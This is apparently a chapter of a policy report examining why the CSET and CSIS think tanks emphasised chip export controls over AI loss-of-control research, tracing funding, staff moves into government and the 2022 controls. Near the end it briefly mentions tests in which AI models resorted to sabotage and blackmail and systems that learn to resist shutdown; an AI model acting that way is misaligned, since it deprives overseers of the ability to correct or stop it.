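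Open Philanthropy probably knew what it was funding. It knew the founders' backgrounds, and Matheny described the research streams publicly at the start. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. He included Danzig's report, CSET's 2019 paper on AI safety among the great powers, and analyses of the AI workforce and semiconductor supply chains, including one by CSET's Saif Khan. He evidently saw the research on chips as part of what Open Philanthropy was paying for. The 2021 renewal is stronger evidence than his praise, because it committed $38.92 million.

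Alternatively, Open Philanthropy may have been paying for influence that it expected to matter later. Its forecasts make this plausible. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the funder's 2025 account of its strategy, says that in 2016 it saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution arriving within 20 years. If the most important decisions might be a decade or more away, a trusted institution would be more useful than an early paper. On its 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy also referred to advice "over the long run" and said that officials would face more demands for action if AI kept improving.

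Toner illustrated how such influence might work by telling Wiblin and Harris about a scene in Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, in which Robert Kennedy changes the course of the Cuban Missile Crisis because he thinks about civilians more than the others in the room. She called the example grandiose, but she thought that people in government could often improve a decision just by having slightly different considerations in mind. By the time of the 2021 renewal, CSET had former staff at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

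Critics see a possible conflict of interest in these appointments. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House under a law that lets the government borrow experts from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it. Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and in 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI fellows hired this way might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

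Moskovitz's investment cannot explain the founding grant, because Anthropic did not exist in 2019. It could in principle have affected the 2021 renewal. The documents show how the White House hired Buchanan, but they do not show that a donor told him what to do. Open Philanthropy was open about wanting to place people in government, which the grant page listed as one of three goals. It is fair to say that it "bought influence" if that means paying to put thoughtful people near important decisions, but there is no good evidence that it controlled what they did there.

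The influence reading has its own weakness, because one can explain almost any silence about loss of control by saying that CSET was saving its credibility. A fairer test is whether CSET used that credibility once the danger seemed closer. CSET has since said that it is expanding its work on frontier AI, but by then the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of catastrophe themselves, so a think tank needed much less credibility to raise the subject.

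Open Philanthropy may have misjudged how much of its concern about accidents would reach officials through a center that mostly wrote about other things. It has not said it regrets the result. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the funder gave grantees wide freedom and supported many who disagreed about the risks, which they called "a feature of our approach, not a bug". They also wrote that democracies must keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. This view is compatible with the 2019 warning about the single-minded pursuit of superiority, but it is much closer to what CSET's readers in government already believed.

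## How did chip export controls become the centers' best-known subject?

In 2019, Toner told a congressional commission that AI was not a widget the United States could keep inside its borders. But the chips that run AI are physical products, and her colleagues at CSET spent the next two years finding out who makes them, what machines the makers need, and which governments could stop the sale. Several of these researchers then joined the Biden administration, which cut China off from the most advanced chips in October 2022. CSIS took up the subject later and became known for explaining the new rules.

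### CSET's case for controlling chips

Saif Khan wrote or co-wrote the main papers. In CSET's *AI Chips*, from April 2020, he and Alexander Mann began by considering what a government could usefully restrict. They dismissed general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms as ineffective targets, much as Toner had, which left hardware.

Training an AI system consists mostly of a huge number of similar, independent calculations. An ordinary processor does them largely in sequence. An AI chip does many at once and uses less precise numbers, which require fewer transistors. Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient at this work than ordinary ones. They equated a thousandfold advantage (about ten doublings) with 26 years of progress in ordinary processors.

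The age of the chips mattered too. Training a leading system could take a month and cost $100 million. Khan and Mann thought it would cost at least ten times more on older AI chips, because old transistors use much more energy. A country with only old chips could still use AI, but it could hardly afford to train leading systems.

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had already identified photolithography machines as the part of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced kind, which cost more than $100 million each. ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only suppliers of the next most advanced kind. American and Japanese companies dominated most of the other equipment that chip factories need.

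Chipmakers label each generation of chips in nanometers, with lower numbers for newer generations. Khan estimated that without foreign equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90-nanometer chips, while leading AI chips needed 16 nanometers or less. He expected China to depend on foreign tools for at least another decade. He thought China most lacked the know-how that engineers pick up by doing the work, which it could not get from blueprints or by spending more money.

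The United States and its partners already required licenses for these machines, but governments often granted them. Khan described a regime in which officials would instead refuse most or all applications. He also listed the drawbacks. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, earned 30 percent of its revenue in China. Companies might move to countries without controls, as satellite makers had once done, and China might retaliate.

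Carrick Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, saw substantial risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but called export controls complicated tools that require balancing competing interests. Two months later, in spring 2020, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) took a firmer tone, stating that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced chip factories without this equipment.

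### A menu for officials

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) turned the research into numbered options that officials could use, from 1A (control lithography only) to 8 (control access to cloud computing), with a flowchart for choosing among them. Its appendices list the companies exposed to China and estimate how much profit they would lose.

The options are ordered to fit a strategy in which the United States and its allies would first deny China the tools, materials and software to run advanced chip factories. If that didn't work, they could restrict the software and intellectual property that Chinese companies use to design chips. Either way, China would have to keep importing its best chips, and the exporting countries could then refuse to sell for particular purposes, such as nuclear weapons design or mass surveillance. But Khan advised the allies to "broadly permit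 chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses" and to avoid acting alone where other suppliers existed.

Khan's case for export controls included a safety argument. He wrote that control over chip production would let democracies ensure that AI and other technologies "are developed and deployed safely and ethically". But the dangers he named were arms races, repression and weapons, which are all forms of misuse that a government would have to choose. The brief proposed to counter them with leverage over the Chinese government, which would not help if an American laboratory lost control of its own system.

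### From CSET to the White House

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had all moved from CSET to the Biden administration by 2021, in the National Security Council or the White House science office. Chris McGuire joined them from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which recommended chip controls in its 2021 report.

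Matheny held three posts at once, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*: deputy assistant to the president, the science office's deputy director for national security, and coordinator at the National Security Council. Chhabra became the council's senior director for technology and national security. At CSET he had co-written a February 2020 paper on working with allies to shape the future of AI.

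As early as the presidential transition, around the time Khan's menu came out, the group had instructions to start on equipment controls. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra became a key architect of the policy and won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, but to "use a scalpel" on the controls themselves, which he wanted to be narrow.

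Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but they did not come out until October. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. In August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China sent warplanes and fired missiles around the island, and a former official said this made steps already under way more urgent. That month the government privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it would need licenses to sell its best chips to China. Matheny had left the White House in June, before the rules came out, according to the Washington Examiner.

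Allen, who worked for a different think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the national security commission were the two most influential outside institutions on chip export controls. But CSET did not invent the method. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. McGuire credited that administration with showing that the government had the legal tools.

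CSET probably contributed a detailed plan and, more importantly, the people to carry it out. Other think tanks publish plans that officials ignore, but few have researchers who join the White House within months, with the support of the president's national security adviser.

### The October 2022 controls

The administration published its chip export rules on October 7, 2022. Allen explained them in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which describes four points of control, each of which blocks a way around another.

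Under the export controls, companies needed a license to sell China any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on many chips linked together. A fast chip for a game console, which works alone, stayed legal to sell. Officials told sellers to presume that any application would be denied. The rule covered every buyer in China because attempts to single out the military had failed. After the U.S. government barred Intel from selling processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, the university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers.

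China could respond by designing its own AI chips, but the three leading makers of chip design software had most of their staff in the United States. A Chinese company might use pirated software, so the rules also barred factories anywhere in the world from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. A factory that broke this rule risked losing access to American equipment.

To keep China from making the chips at home, the rules also restricted the equipment used to make advanced processors (roughly 16 nanometers and below) and advanced memory chips. They even covered older tools for the 14-nanometer factory at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Allen thought the United States was trying to put that production line out of business.

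Finally, China could build its own chipmaking machines, but the rules also restricted American components for those. Allen judged these components the most durable American advantage and wrote that without them China would be starting from scratch.

Compared with what Khan had advised in January 2021, the controls were much tougher on chips.

| Point of control | Khan's advice, January 2021 | October 2022 controls |
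|---|---|---|
| Chips | Allow most commercial sales and refuse dangerous uses | Refuse nearly all sales of high-end AI chips to China |
| Design software for Chinese chip designers | Keep in reserve | Restrict, and bar foreign factories from making their high-end AI chips |
| Manufacturing equipment | Refuse licenses jointly with allies | Refuse licenses at once and seek allies' help afterwards |
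| Components for Chinese toolmakers | No separate option | Restrict |

The Wire China gives a similar account of events inside the government, where the plan first covered equipment and officials later extended it to chips. Once in office, the researchers from CSET went further than CSET had in its publications. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to follow the American lead only in January 2023.

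### Did Allen's paper shape the rules?

Allen's paper came out too late to affect the October 2022 controls. It refers to a statement that Taiwan's government made on October 8, the day after the rules appeared, and Biden had approved the policy months before. Allen worked at the Pentagon until 2022, so he may have taken part in discussions there, but The Wire China quotes him as an analyst and does not list him among the officials who designed the policy. He was running a CSIS project on AI governance when he wrote the paper, and the Wadhwani center did not exist yet.

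The paper did shape how people understood the rules. For a month, investors and industry experts had known only that Nvidia and its rival AMD could no longer sell certain chips to China. Many thought this would backfire by handing Chinese chip companies a captive market. Allen said their reasoning was sound, but that they had seen only one part of the policy. The other three parts were meant to stop Chinese companies from filling the gap. He also wrote, memorably, that the United States was strangling parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill".

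Other analysts drew on Allen's account. CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, a later paper on the same rules, credits him for its list of the government's four objectives. The following year, The Wire China introduced him as one of the most influential analysts in Washington on chip controls. So when CSIS launched the Wadhwani center in April 2023 with Allen as director, officials already associated him with chips. Ten days later, he testified on export controls and investment screening to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Allen 2023, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*).

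Allen may have had more influence on later versions of the rules. His 2022 paper warned that the controls did not cover Chinese-owned companies in other countries, which could buy extra chips for their data centers abroad and smuggle them into China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. Allen had pointed out this gap, although others could have noticed it too.

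### Following the rules abroad

Since the United States makes neither ASML's lithography machines nor Tokyo Electron's tools, the policy depended on other governments. In March 2025, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* examined what those governments could legally do. It shows how technical the centers' work on chips had become.

The researchers sorted controls into four kinds. A government can restrict a listed *item*, such as a type of machine. It can restrict a named *user*, as the United States does with companies on its Entity List. It can restrict a *use*, such as making advanced chips, whatever the item. Or it can restrict *services*, for example by barring its citizens from repairing a machine in China, even one that contains nothing American. They then compared US powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan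 and China.

Allies mostly had the power to add items to their export control lists. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under a 1949 law, and the Netherlands used an EU provision meant for public security and human rights. But no ally had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and none had publicly blacklisted Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had. Most allied systems rest on international agreements about weapons, which are slow to change. Adding an item to the main agreement on dual-use goods can take up to three years and needs the consent of every member, including Russia.

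China had passed at least five laws since 2020 to build similar powers. The researchers concluded that allies lagged behind partly because they lacked legal authority, but also because they lacked enforcement staff and, in some cases, the will.

The October 2022 controls also relied on a new reading of an existing rule, which let the government restrict Americans' work abroad if it supported weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department decided that helping to make advanced chips in China could count as such support. It could therefore apply the rule to AI without showing that an AI system was dangerous in itself.

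Allen was still making the case for the policy in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025. He called the denial of advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most strategically significant move the United States had made in the AI race. He thought the equipment controls, where Khan had started six years earlier, mattered most. Allen also argued against simple accounts of whether controls work. He disputed critics' claim that they push China to build its own industry, since China came to dominate solar cells and grew strong in electric cars without such controls.

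In his testimony, Allen cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who predicted AI with all human cognitive abilities in perhaps five to ten years, and a revolution ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Allen uses the forecast to explain why analysts expected just five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, then discusses the chips that such money buys. He took very capable AI seriously and concluded that the United States needed to stay ahead, whereas a reader worried about loss of control would ask whether anyone could manage such a system.

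### Why the subject suited a think tank

Chips can be counted, and Khan could look up ASML's market share, the price of a machine and the percentage of a company's sales that went to China. An analyst could use these figures to predict what would happen if the Dutch stopped selling the machines to China, and readers could later check the prediction against the chips that Chinese factories made.

The centers could also send their analysis to a specific office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules on exports of commercial technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the bureau firm legal authority. BIS asks the public to comment on proposed rules, and CSET researchers submitted a formal response on advanced chips in January 2024 (CSET 2024). Congress sets the bureau's budget, so Allen could ask legislators for funding.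 CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* complains that the budget does not match the strategy.

A researcher could more or less draft an export control rule. A government lawyer could put a sentence like "Presume denial for lithography tools below this threshold" into a regulation, and the many officials who wanted to do something about China could act on it without waiting for a new law.

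In 2021, a researcher who wanted a comparable rule about loss of control would have had a much harder time. It was unclear what number the rule would use, because the amount of compute gives a rough idea of how capable a model is, but not of whether people can stop it. There was also no office in charge, and Allen was still pointing this out to the Senate in 2023.

Still, the numerical thresholds in the chip rules were hard to set. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls with modified chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell under the threshold. According to CSIS, BIS later found that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. It restricted them a year after the original controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, the model that set off a sell-off in American stocks in early 2025. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export rules at BIS under Biden,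 told The Wire China that deciding where to draw the line was "a fraught process" and that the rules needed constant updating.

Each new rule gave think tanks more work, because analysts had to explain it, find its gaps and propose the next one. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* counts eight major actions in the update of December 2, 2024 alone, which added 140 companies to the Entity List. The second Trump administration then began using the controls as leverage in trade talks. In August 2025 it let Nvidia sell a restricted chip to China again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which gave analysts another policy to debate.

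Cloud computing was option 8 in Khan's 2021 brief, and it was still a subject at CSIS five years later. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a regulation to limit China's remote access to advanced compute, and Kurland (2026) soon discussed the regulation's implications in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, written for CSIS.

Wessner (2026), of CSIS, argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure the lasting American lead their supporters hope for, and that the government should pair narrow restrictions with steady investment at home. This is a disagreement about how to compete with China, and by 2026 a researcher could work on it full-time without asking whether anyone could control the AI that the chips were for.

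### Controls on the models themselves

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government used export controls to order the American AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for all customers.

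The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* describes the June order as the first time the government had treated a frontier model, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. In January 2025 the Biden administration had already published a rule creating a control category for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone copying the model would need. The government did not publish the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that outsiders knew of it through Anthropic, which said that the order cited "national security authorities".

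The order lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos in a letter to the company, saying it had addressed the risks behind the shutdown, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

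Both centers had people ready to comment because of their work on chips. Five days after the order, Hanna Dohmen, who had written about chip controls for CSET, explained it to The Verge in *Anthropic got hit by export rules nobody understands* (2026), which CSET lists as its own. At CSIS, Kate Koren, Kevin Kurland and Mehta wrote the main analysis, *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic's Latest Models*. Mehta runs the Wadhwani AI Center, but Koren and Kurland belong to the CSIS economics program, which studies trade.

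William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, described the risks of controlling too little and too much in a CSIS column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He wrote that controlling too little can let an enemy acquire something dangerous, while controlling too much costs American companies the revenue they need for the next generation of products and encourages foreigners to develop substitutes. He had seen this happen with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption.

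Reinsch thought both camps in Washington were wrong. Hawks, who want to keep the best technology at home, underestimate how quickly others will replace it. Their opponents, who want to sell American AI everywhere so that it becomes the world standard, ignore how much of it will leak to China and Russia. He expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with more testing and better defenses against cyberattack, but he had no faith in a permanent technical fix. He saw "no clear better choice" and fell back on the advice that a country in a race should run faster.

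Reinsch mentions loss of control once in the column, when he says that unregulated access to AI is dangerous "whether one believes AI is an existential threat to humanity or not". That wording lets him set the question aside and write about who may use a model and who might steal it. Export law is designed for that problem, and his advice to run faster is a sensible response to a foreign rival. But running faster would do nothing about a model that its own developer could not control, and Danzig had warned in 2018 that racing for superiority made such failures more likely.

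In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls could also keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). "You can't give models the control over humans," he said in the same interview.

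## What did government clients and donors ask for?

Officials who wanted to compete with China could immediately use research on chips. Until recently, few officials had a similar use for research on loss of control. This difference in demand probably explains much of what CSIS and CSET published, although no public evidence shows that a client or donor told either center to avoid writing about loss of control.

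### How demand reaches a think tank

A congressional committee picks a hearing's subject before it looks for witnesses. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists two hearings among the year's highlights, and both were about protecting American technology. William Hannas testified to a Senate committee about how China acquires technology from abroad. Toner, who had co-written much of CSET's safety work, testified to a House subcommittee about trade secrets in AI.

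Commissions and agencies also ask for help. CSET's biotechnology team briefed congressional staff, security agencies and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. CSET says its findings directly informed the commission's final recommendations. When the Trump administration asked the public for information on high-skilled immigration, CSET's workforce team sent a formal response.

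Much of the demand is less formal. In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner said there was "steady demand" for CSET's work from subject experts in government. They find it useful that the research is public, because anyone can forward a link, while internal government reports are often classified and hard to share. Toner said CSET's staff also seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation.

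The questions can be very basic. One agency was deciding whether to write about "generative AI", "large language models" or "foundation models" in an influential policy document, and told CSET that an explainer on these terms had directly influenced its decision. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET asked officials what data they had for this work and what more they would need.

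In both cases officials already had something to write or enforce, and a researcher who helped them could soon see the results, which appeals to people who went into policy research to change policy. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said that Open Philanthropy's money gave the center more freedom to find "the most important problems that are most relevant to people in Washington". He still judged a problem partly by whether agencies and Congress cared about it, even when describing the center's freedom.

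### Competition with China came first

Toner told ChinaTalk that when she started in the field, around 2017, people in AI would ask why anyone talked about an AI race with China and give AI-specific reasons why there wasn't one. She had to explain that the US national security establishment was already turning toward strategic competition with China and saw AI as one small part of it. She said officials considered the AI community's arguments "irrelevant noise".

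If she is right, someone who wrote about chips in 2019 was helping with a project that much of the government had already begun, but anyone writing about misalignment first had to persuade the same officials that it was a problem.

In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". For example, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

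Transformer gives industry a larger role than Toner does. It traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and says companies then used those fears to win contracts and fend off regulation. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, CSIS and Booz Allen, a defense contractor, described the coming contest as at least as consequential as the space race. CSIS therefore helped, in a small way, to create the demand that its AI center later served. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

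The two accounts are compatible. Officials wanted to compete with China, and companies learned to present their requests as ways to do so. Officials' interest in competition also lasted. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Transformer quotes, wrote that who is winning the AI race is among the questions officials in Washington ask them most often.

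James Palmer of *Foreign Policy* thinks the AI race is popular partly because it is easy to talk about. Palmer (2025) pointed out in *China Brief* that the United States has a lead to defend in AI, whereas in clean energy it would have to spend vast sums just to compete again. He added that AI money was flowing through Washington just as think tanks were losing federal grants and needed any support they could get.

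Writers could still interest China-minded officials in safety by arguing, as Danzig had, that an arms race makes accidents more likely. CSET's first safety paper, in 2019, was about AI safety among the great powers. But this argument tends to lead to restraint or to cooperation with the rival, and proposing either can hurt politicians politically. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation in 2026, on a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

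### One study's route to Congress

CSET's study of Chinese military contracts shows how widely research can spread when officials already want it. CSET had already studied nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020, according to its *Military-Civil Fusion* page.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who sells AI to the PLA. The researchers collected 2,857 contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They identified the notices about AI using Chinese keywords and, separately, an OpenAI language model, and a person settled disagreements between the two methods. The model also extracted the winners, bidders and prices, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

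Among the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were still state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. These won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and the vast majority faced no US sanctions.

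McFaul and colleagues acknowledged that they had no classified documents, and they did not claim that the public ones were representative. About 2,090 of the notices gave a price. Those contracts totaled $535.5 million, or roughly a quarter of a million dollars each, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Many of the apparently private companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

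They also advised caution, warning that blanket restrictions on working with Chinese universities could damage American science. They wanted the government to hinder the PLA while letting harmless collaboration continue. Bresnick saw that Washington might prefer a cruder approach. "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy," he said in the Wall Street Journal's exclusive on the study, which CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes.

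CSET held a conference, China's AI Leap, on October 7, 2025, according to CSET's *Events* page. The keynote speaker was John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. In a December 3 op-ed in The Hill, Bresnick and McFaul argued that relaxing chip controls would endanger national security and pointed to new evidence that the Chinese military was acquiring and using American chips, according to CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025).

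Five days later, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. On December 12, seven Democratic senators protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They cited the op-ed in a footnote to support their claim that China wants the chips partly for military and cyber operations.

That footnote is modest public evidence for CSET's claim that the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports, and it cites the op-ed rather than the study. Moolenaar also wrote to Lutnick about Nvidia in a January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), but the procurement research he cited there came from the Jamestown Foundation, another think tank. Congress evidently wanted this kind of evidence enough to take it from several sources.

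CSET kept supplying research on China's military AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals and found that it wants AI for every domain of warfare. McFaul and Bresnick drew on the same kind of documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, in April 2026, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee prepared to discuss a package of bills on chips and AI technology. They reported, for instance, that a PLA laboratory had asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips in May 2025, although the United States restricts their export.

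The 2025 study was about suppliers and emphasized trade-offs. The 2026 brief was about chips, and in it McFaul and Bresnick concluded that tighter restrictions might cost industry something but that "inaction risks far graver consequences". They had found new documents, which may fully justify the firmer tone, though one would also expect that tone from researchers who follow the questions Congress is asking.

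The senators asked Lutnick twelve questions, on subjects from smuggling to his meetings with Nvidia's chief executive. None was about whether anyone could control the AI that the chips would run. CSET might have been able to address this using its contract data, since the PLA's purchases included testing and evaluation technology. A paper on how carefully the Chinese military checks its AI systems would have interested Danzig, but no committee was about to vote on that subject.

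### What could a paper on misalignment have done?

If CSET had published an equally careful paper in 2021 on AI systems that learn to resist being switched off, a news outlet might have covered it. In 2025, for example, HuffPost covered tests in which models resorted to sabotage and blackmail.

An official who read the paper in 2021 and fully agreed with it could have done little to act on it. The House has a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, whose chairman holds hearings and gives speeches, but none on keeping AI under control. The Commerce Department had an office that wrote rules on chips, but it did not announce an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models until November 2023, and the institute had no power to stop a company from releasing one.

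Congress began asking about loss of control in 2023, at least occasionally. That July, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee took testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists who warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. But this was one hearing, whereas CSET's China researchers received questions regularly. Two years later, CSET still described automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better ones, as "largely absent from policy conversations", although AI insiders discussed it more and more. Automated AI research is closely related to loss of control, because people may find it harder to control systems that they had little part in building.

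There is no clear date when agencies began to want work on loss of control. The government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that officials by then saw frontier models themselves as a security problem. But they used export law, which a specialist in chip controls could explain better than a specialist in alignment.

### Who pays for the work

Donors can create a demand of their own. CSET thanks the following for gifts made in 2025:

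| Size of gift | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Craig Falls, Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | Hewlett Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, Eric Schmidt, Smith Richardson Foundation |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple, Forterra, Leidos |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation, Joel Farquhar, NVIDIA, Richard Danzig |

Several of these donors have a commercial interest in what CSET writes about. Google.org is the charitable arm of Google, which builds frontier AI, Leidos and Forterra sell to the military, and Nvidia makes AI chips. Schmidt used to run Google and chaired the national commission that recommended chip controls in 2021. The Danzig on the list is presumably the Danzig who wrote *Technology Roulette*.

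Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. An undated CSET page about its funding places Open Philanthropy alone in the band above $10 million, which probably reflects its total gifts over the years. CSET said in 2021 that its founding funder's money would cover it to 2025, so the center may still have been spending that money that year without receiving more. There is no public sign that Coefficient Giving has renewed the support.

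That could greatly affect CSET's budget. The gifts in the table total at least about $2.4 million and could be worth much more, because the top band has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant alone was worth about $13 million a year. A center that relies on many companies and foundations has more reason to think about what each of them wants. But this cannot explain why CSET wrote little about loss of control before 2024, when a single patient funder paid for most of its work.

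Some of CSET's smaller donors did name subjects. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page, the first grant for the center's CyberAI program covered how attackers and defenders could use AI, as well as "accident risk in cyber operations". Hewlett renewed the program in March 2022 with $3 million over three years. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2022) page lists the ways AI applications can fail as one of the program's three topics, alongside geostrategic competition. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) page describes a later grant of $275,000 and mentions jobs, military uses, biotechnology and geopolitics, but not accidents. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* page records $250,000 for work on the opportunities and risks of generative AI in the federal government. None of these donors asked for or ruled out research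 on systems that escape human control.

CSIS has a broader mix of donors than CSET. Its *Our Donors* page, which covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the year to September 2025, has a category for the US and allied governments, so CSIS takes money from some of the governments it advises. The page groups donors by type, not by program, so it does not show who funds the Wadhwani AI Center beyond the founding $5 million from Romesh Wadhwani. CSET describes itself as philanthropically funded, although the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, supported one of its workshops in 2025.

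Both centers promise their researchers independence. CSET says it works "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives" and takes money only from funders who respect this independence. Its employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in an internal register, reviews them regularly and whenever a new project begins, and can require a researcher to step back from a project.

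CSET's treatment of Nvidia suggests that the center takes the promise seriously. Nvidia gave it money in 2025, and that December two CSET researchers publicly argued against selling more Nvidia chips to China. In their April 2026 brief, they named Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and disputed his claim that the Chinese military doesn't need American chips. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, so CSET was not risking much, but it clearly did not let the donor decide what it could say.

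Rules like these protect a researcher's conclusions better than they protect the choice of subject. A donor who dislikes a finding has to complain about it, and someone will probably notice. But if no donor or official asks about a subject, disclosure and recusal rules don't apply.

### Did demand keep loss of control out?

In 2021 CSET could ignore its clients more easily than most think tanks could. In CSET's announcement of its larger grant, Murdick said that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being "wedded to short-term project deliverables", and that experts shaped the agenda. He was praising his own center, but a three-year grant for general support does give that kind of freedom.

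CSET sometimes worked on topics before they drew wide attention. It says that many people saw its whole field as niche when it opened in 2019, and that its main paper on AI chips came out a year before semiconductor shortages made front-page news. It published *AI Accidents* when few officials were asking about the subject. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on automated AI research, a topic it described as largely absent from policy discussions.

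So CSET wrote about both chips and safety before there was much demand for either. Officials then took up the chip research, hired some of the researchers and came back with more questions, which led to more papers. *AI Accidents* gave officials sensible recommendations but drew no comparable response. Demand seems to have affected what CSET kept working on more than what it tried first.

The explanation works less well for the content of the safety papers. Officials' lack of interest might explain why CSET published ten papers on safety instead of fifty, but it does not explain why Arnold and Toner, in a brief they had already decided to write, gave one sentence to systems that learn to resist control. They may have expected officials to stop reading if they went further, but they have not said so.

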